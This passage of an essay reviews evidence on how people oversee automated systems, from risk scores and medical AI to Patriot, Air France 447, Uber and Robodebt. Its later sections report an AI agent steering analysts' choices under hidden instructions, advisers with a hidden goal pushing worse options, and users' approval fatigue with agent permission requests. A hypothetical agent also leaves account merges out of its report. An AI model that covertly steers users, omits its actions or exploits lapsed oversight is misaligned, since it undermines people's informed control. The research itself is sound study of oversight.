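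The workers achieved this without deferring to the score. They directed investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, whatever the algorithm had predicted for them, and early results suggested that they investigated fewer of the families it rated as high risk. Grimon and Mills found that workers examined other information more closely, possibly because a score summarising the family's history left them more time to consider what had just happened. Workers using the algorithm also did better than the researchers estimated the algorithm would have done alone.

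Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while lower-risk cases changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

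A drop in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a drop in injuries, because placing a child in foster care also ends reports about life at home. Removing a child from a family can also cause serious harm. Still, both trials found benefits, although workers followed the score much less closely in the first. An agency that judged its tool by how often staff agreed with it could have mistaken that trial for a failure.

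### Breast screening and clinic visits

The screening programme usually decides how many radiologists read each mammogram, and the normal number is two. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this usual screening or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. This resembles selective automation, except that a radiologist still read every image.

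Screening with AI had already detected more cancers in the trial. But a programme with fewer second readings might also miss some cancers that would appear later. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

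| | AI-supported screening | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports that the reading workload fell by 44 percent. The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that the programme could reduce the number of readings without missing many more cancers, and weaker evidence that it missed fewer.

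For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers may otherwise have surfaced after the trial stopped counting, and treating those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many were of each kind. It also tested all parts of AI-supported screening together, so it's unclear how much the marks on the images helped the radiologists.

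In Kenya, an AI system called AI Consult checks the notes clinicians make during a visit. Most of its users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. OpenAI, whose model the system uses, describes it as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and found that clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

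Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients got better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the system from April to July 2025. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns from the AI's advice may apply it to later patients seen without the AI.

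Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment matters because patients at some clinics were split unevenly between the groups, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

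The AI group had better records, and experts were more likely to rate its recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But the system reads the notes and prompts clinicians to improve them, so it may raise these ratings more than it improves care. Deaths and hospital admissions are a better measure, but they are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

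The effect may also have been small because clinicians often did not follow the system's advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had issued a red alert, its most serious warning. They considered the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of these cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of the cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

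The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully only 195 times, so in at least 521 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it partly or not at all. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance. The experts may not have known some things the clinician knew about the patient, such as whether the family could pay for a test, but that would have to explain a great many cases.

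Nobody in the trial had a special incentive to follow the advice. Korom and colleagues had found that the earlier benefits depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the system. Agweyu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. Newer models might give better advice, but this won't help much if clinicians act on so little of it.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who get used to a machine's help may do worse without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

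Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

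Other things changed between the two periods, so the fall doesn't prove deskilling, although many readers took it as proof. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for the change in workload in the same way.

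The detection rate was also only 25.3 percent in examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 percent before the system arrived. If the doctors had merely become dependent on the system, they should have done at least as well with it as before. If adenomas had become harder to find, or less common among the patients, the rate would have fallen both with and without AI. The drop with AI could be due to chance, though, and doctors who had become less attentive might also have done worse with the AI on.

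Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women in the group, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a change that chance could explain. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

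Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But for the same reason, it is hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. That would be closer to complacency than to a loss of ability, and might disappear if the AI were permanently removed.

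A Norwegian trial examined what happens after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

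| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. After losing the AI, neither group had a detection rate significantly different from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' final rate was higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustment for which doctor performed each examination.

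These results don't rule out a loss of skill among the experienced doctors of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had many months to improve with practice, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. The two studies can both be right if doctors pay less attention on days without AI while they still have it on other days, and recover once they no longer have it at all. The AI may also have had no lasting effect in either country.

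Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied the situation closest to the Polish one in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates maintained them. The study covered a single hospital, and three years of practice could again have masked a loss of skill. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy therefore comes mainly from the Polish study, which is inconclusive because its results are easy to explain in other ways.

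### Why professionals override advice

Part of the contrast with laboratory participants arises because researchers measure different things. In experiments with planted errors, they measure how often people accept bad advice, while in field studies they usually measure how often people depart from any advice, most of which may be good. The same person can do badly on both measures. A Kenyan clinician who ignores many sound warnings might also accept most of the unsound ones, and this wouldn't show in the trial's overall figures.

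Professionals also have more information than the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study, who had only their memory of a symbol to weigh against a robot's opinion. A hotline worker can read the family's file and question the caller, which probably helped the staff in Allegheny County depart from wrong scores. But extra information can also mislead, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to give their own impressions less weight.

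Evidence from courts suggests that having to answer for a decision can make professionals more willing to follow an algorithm, though it may also give them a reason to insist on their own judgment. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation leaves judges with less to lose from a mistake, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

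Public scrutiny can also make judges follow an algorithm's recommendations when doing so protects them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Whether accountability leads to more overrides therefore depends on which decision would be easier to defend, which may not be the more accurate one.

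Feedback in real work is often slow and one-sided. A judge hears about the released defendant who commits a robbery, but a judge who overrides the algorithm to detain someone may never see evidence that this was a mistake, and could repeat it for years. Doctors seldom learn right away that they have missed an adenoma. This could explain why most judges' overrides are no better than random despite long experience, although none of the court studies tested this explanation.

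Selection affects both kinds of research. Laboratory participants are mostly novices, and they may assume they are supposed to use the AI system an experimenter has given them. Experimenters also choose which advice to make wrong. At work, professionals choose which recommendations to override, so the cases they override are likely to be unusual. Comparing override rates in the two settings is therefore weak evidence of whether professionals are better at resisting bad advice. Giving the same professionals the same wrong advice in a simulation and at work would be more informative, but no hospital could plant errors in the care of real patients. The faulty scores in Allegheny County came close to the workplace half of that test by accident.

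## What accident investigations show

Field studies compare results across hundreds or thousands of cases, but they reveal little about what a professional saw and thought during any one of them. Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure from recorders, wreckage and interviews, sometimes second by second. They can find causes that no experimenter would have thought to test, such as a missing radio code.

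Accident investigators see only the failures, since nobody investigates an uneventful shift. If operators had stopped watching their screens before nine out of ten accidents, inattention could be dangerous, or operators could just be inattentive nine-tenths of the time. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

### Why people get the hardest cases

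In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people often fail when a machine hands control back to them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator therefore gets little practice at running the process by hand. A practiced operator can adjust an industrial process in a few smooth steps, but someone out of practice may overshoot and make the process swing, and then can't tell whether the fault or their own correction is the cause.

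Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

When the alarm sounds, the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the fault is probably unusual, since the machine handles the ordinary ones. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was beyond control.

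Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in each shift, or practice in a simulator if that was impractical. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. Failures that fast need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant. The most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely intervene.

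Laboratory evidence broadly supports this argument. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of a task or takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. In the table, 1 would mean that a measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

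| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve people's performance until it failed, and then to worsen it. The pattern was strongest in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown averaged −0.90, although that seems to rest on only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The correlations measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so they can't show whether the everyday gains outweigh the occasional losses. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict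 how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft, using a computer to classify what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

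On 22 March, a Patriot crew's radar display in Kuwait showed a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification system didn't reply to the battery's signal because of a fault its airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Most of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

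The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and they could have been killed if they had waited and the target had been a real missile.

Commanders then added a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, describes how this check failed on 2 April. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the display. The officer in charge ordered launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode this allowed the system to fire. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

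The official summary differs on some points. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each report made the other operators more confident, but agreement is weak confirmation when operators use the same kind of radar and software.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at 18 percent, because two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, which works out to one shootdown for every 20,500. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or one for about every 4,500 flights, so if the computer had mistaken one flight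 in 4,500 for a missile, about half its alarms would have been false. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage.

Both shootdowns fit Bainbridge's account of lost skill. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles and said that some of the skills officers needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied" over that period. Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed the computer's classification errors, but that this information never made it into the crews' training. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so his criticism isn't purely hindsight.

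*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Nobody was disciplined. After the second shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and traced the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

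The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred units from firing without its permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after that.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the speed readings became incorrect at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence.

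The copilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain came back about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected but couldn't work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The instruments were also confusing. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) describes how the copilot may have followed a display that indicated he should pull up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. It could start again when the copilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the problem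 back.

This is close to the sequence Bainbridge described, but the accident alone makes the task look harder than it usually was. The BEA also studied earlier flights on which Airbus crews lost their speed readings while cruising, and those crews kept control.

Most of the causes BEA lists are things the crew did or failed to do, but its investigations don't assign blame. The courts had to assign it, and they disagreed. In 2023 a French court cleared Airbus and Air France because it found no certain link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*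 (2026). The legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019.

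The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator therefore got a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

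The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and police found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and did too little to keep operators from becoming complacent.

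One crash can't show how common such distraction is. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that only some earlier studies found that drivers look away from the road much more when a car partly drives itself.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

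### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. Officials treated it as routine automation, and nobody had to take over in an emergency. The scheme compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax records usually showed only totals for longer periods, so the system spread each total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

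For example, someone might claim benefits while they had no income in the first half of a year, then earn A$26,000 from a job in the second half. The system would assume an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, and so treat benefits from the first half as overpayments. The software would have done the sum correctly, but the rule was wrong, so the error affected everyone whose income had varied in this way.

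Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old or face a debt. Many didn't understand from the letters how the agency had calculated what they owed. There was time to catch the mistake, since recipients had weeks to respond and the government had years to notice it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way had no legal basis. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government continued the practice without appealing the ruling.

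In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. Refunds could not reverse all the harm. Two young men killed themselves after learning of their debts, and their mothers gave evidence to a royal commission. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The government repaid the money and settled a class action. The commission referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Until then, it had mostly been up to the people accused to prove the system wrong.

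### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the people closest to an automated system often take the blame for failures they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

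The four cases fit this account to different degrees. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez over the Tempe crash, although Uber had chosen the one-second delay and the single operator. But Vasquez could have watched the road, so the case is less clear than that of the Air France copilots, who were trying to save the aircraft. The copilots took much of the early public blame, but the appeals court eventually held the two companies wholly responsible. The Patriot crews were not punished, and Robodebt had no operator who could have stopped each false debt.

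The pattern Elish describes is therefore a risk that does not arise in every case. Blaming only the last person involved can be unsafe as well as unfair, because it gives an organisation less reason to change the training or the design. The outcome of a decision can also distort blame, as it did in the experiment where people judged agents who had left an investment to an algorithm.

### Why automation has worked in airliners

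Despite these accidents, flying has become far safer since the 1960s, as airlines have automated more of it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control also contributed, but the out-of-the-loop problem has clearly not cancelled out the gains.

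Airline pilots have training that many users of AI lack: they qualify on a particular type of aircraft and regularly practise emergencies in simulators. The Air France 447 accident exposed a gap in that training, and BEA's 41 recommendations included changes to it. By contrast, Hawley found that Patriot crews often moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Few hospitals or offices make staff practise with an AI system that is failing. Few routinely test how well staff work without AI, although such tests could reveal the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

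Airliners also have two pilots and duplicates of critical equipment. This protects passengers only if the duplicates don't fail together. On Air France 447, the speed probes failed together when they iced over. AI models that check each other can also fail together.

Aviation authorities also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The public AI Incident Database, by contrast, relies heavily on published accounts. Its entry on the F/A-18 shootdown, for instance, consists of three news articles and a think tank analysis. If a clerk catches an AI system's error before it does harm, the error will rarely make the news, so other organisations using the same system may never hear of it.

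## AI agents that act for their users

The Patriot computer and the Tempe test car each did one kind of job, and their designers had fixed in advance which actions they could take. An AI agent can do many kinds of work that people do at a computer, and it chooses the steps itself. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to deal with last month's complaints. The agent reads 200 emails, decides which customers deserve a refund, issues the refunds, writes the replies and merges customer accounts that look like duplicates. It then reports that it has dealt with every complaint.

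The owner has delegated several hundred decisions in one sentence, without knowing which ones would come up. Most are routine, but a wrong merge could permanently erase a customer's order history, and the agent's report doesn't mention the merges. An organisation that buys a spam filter or a risk score can assess the stakes before giving the machine any authority, whereas an agent can run into a high-stakes decision in the middle of a trivial task.

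People keep more control over the plan than over the details. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent used mainly for writing software, Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division of labour is sensible as long as the details are harmless, but the shop owner has no way of knowing whether they are.

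An agent also has to guess what its user would want when its instructions don't cover a case. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees had a five-minute chat about their reading, and agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' rankings on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

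Users may not be able to tell from the result how well an agent has served them, because the final price doesn't show what a better agent would have got. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees had agents buy and sell goods for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, agents running on a stronger model got better prices than those running on a weaker one, yet the two groups of users gave their deals almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06.

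### Who makes the judgement calls

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts who work alongside an agent keep the important choices for themselves. Such experts might be expected to do so because they see more than a final report. The researchers recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate what effect something had, for about an hour's work with Claude Code.

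The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the five decisions the work involved and the options for each.

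| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to all |

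For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

On the first four decisions, they chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for that option than when it argued for the alternative.

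KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts therefore probably had no opinion for the agent to change. But analysts who had already chosen a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither experience, education, nor a low opinion of AI reliably protected them.

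The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

The agent may have had more influence through the earlier decisions. Its assigned preferences on those four predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than their main result, but such influence is plausible. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6 percent but also raises costs, so that yield per dollar rises by only 1 percent. The service then passes the board's test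 if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per dollar. An agent that has steered the choice of measure therefore has much of the real authority over the recommendation, even though the analyst keeps formal authority.

When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 percent of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's headline overstates the evidence by describing them as following the agent without noticing. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people justifying a statistical method normally give the argument for it without saying who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way,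 a manager reading the explanations could not have told how much the agent had influenced the choices.

Both options were defensible in every decision, so following the agent was not an error, and the 86 percent figure doesn't measure overreliance. An analyst with no preference between two good methods loses nothing by taking a suggestion. The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it.

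The agent's influence is more worrying if many organisations use it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Independent teams would probably choose different methods and sometimes reach different answers, which would show the board that the result depended on the method. Teams that all followed one agent would mostly agree, and the board could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

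The trial may overstate how persuasive an ordinary agent is, because the agent in the trial had instructions to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. They all did a single task with invented data, and no real farm depended on the answer. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

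People's willingness to go along with an AI adviser can do harm when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, which multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 percent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral one.

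An agent's influence can also improve its user's decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails reported as possible scams. Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77 percent relative to a control group. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but researchers can check whether an email is a scam, whereas the choice between yield per hectare and yield per dollar has no right answer to check.

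Users can keep more of the judgement calls by making them before the agent starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents analysed data on an exposure and a disease, framed so that the expected result either fitted or contradicted the model's prior beliefs. For one model, GLM-5.2, the framing changed how often the agent reached a given conclusion by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Even detailed instructions therefore left the agent considerable discretion.

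### Approval habits

Users can keep control of individual actions by having the agent ask before each one. Claude Code worked this way by default in late 2025 and early 2026, the period covered by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users could also switch to automatic approval, or interrupt the agent during a turn, the work it does between a user's message and its next stop.

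| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with automatic approval of every action | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

The figures for automatic approval compare users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions with those who had reached 750. Anthropic interprets the difference to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the records don't show whether they step in at the moments that matter. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been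 more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so there was usually little to watch. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025. That is longer than people can stay attentive to a display where little happens, which is half an hour according to the research Bainbridge cited.

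A user who approves every action hasn't necessarily checked each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. The 97 percent alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking, since most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too. Users may also reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they prefer a different approach.

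Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

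The testers had no files of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people check badly, because it published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which stayed the same throughout. Some of the decline could still come from differences between people, if those who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

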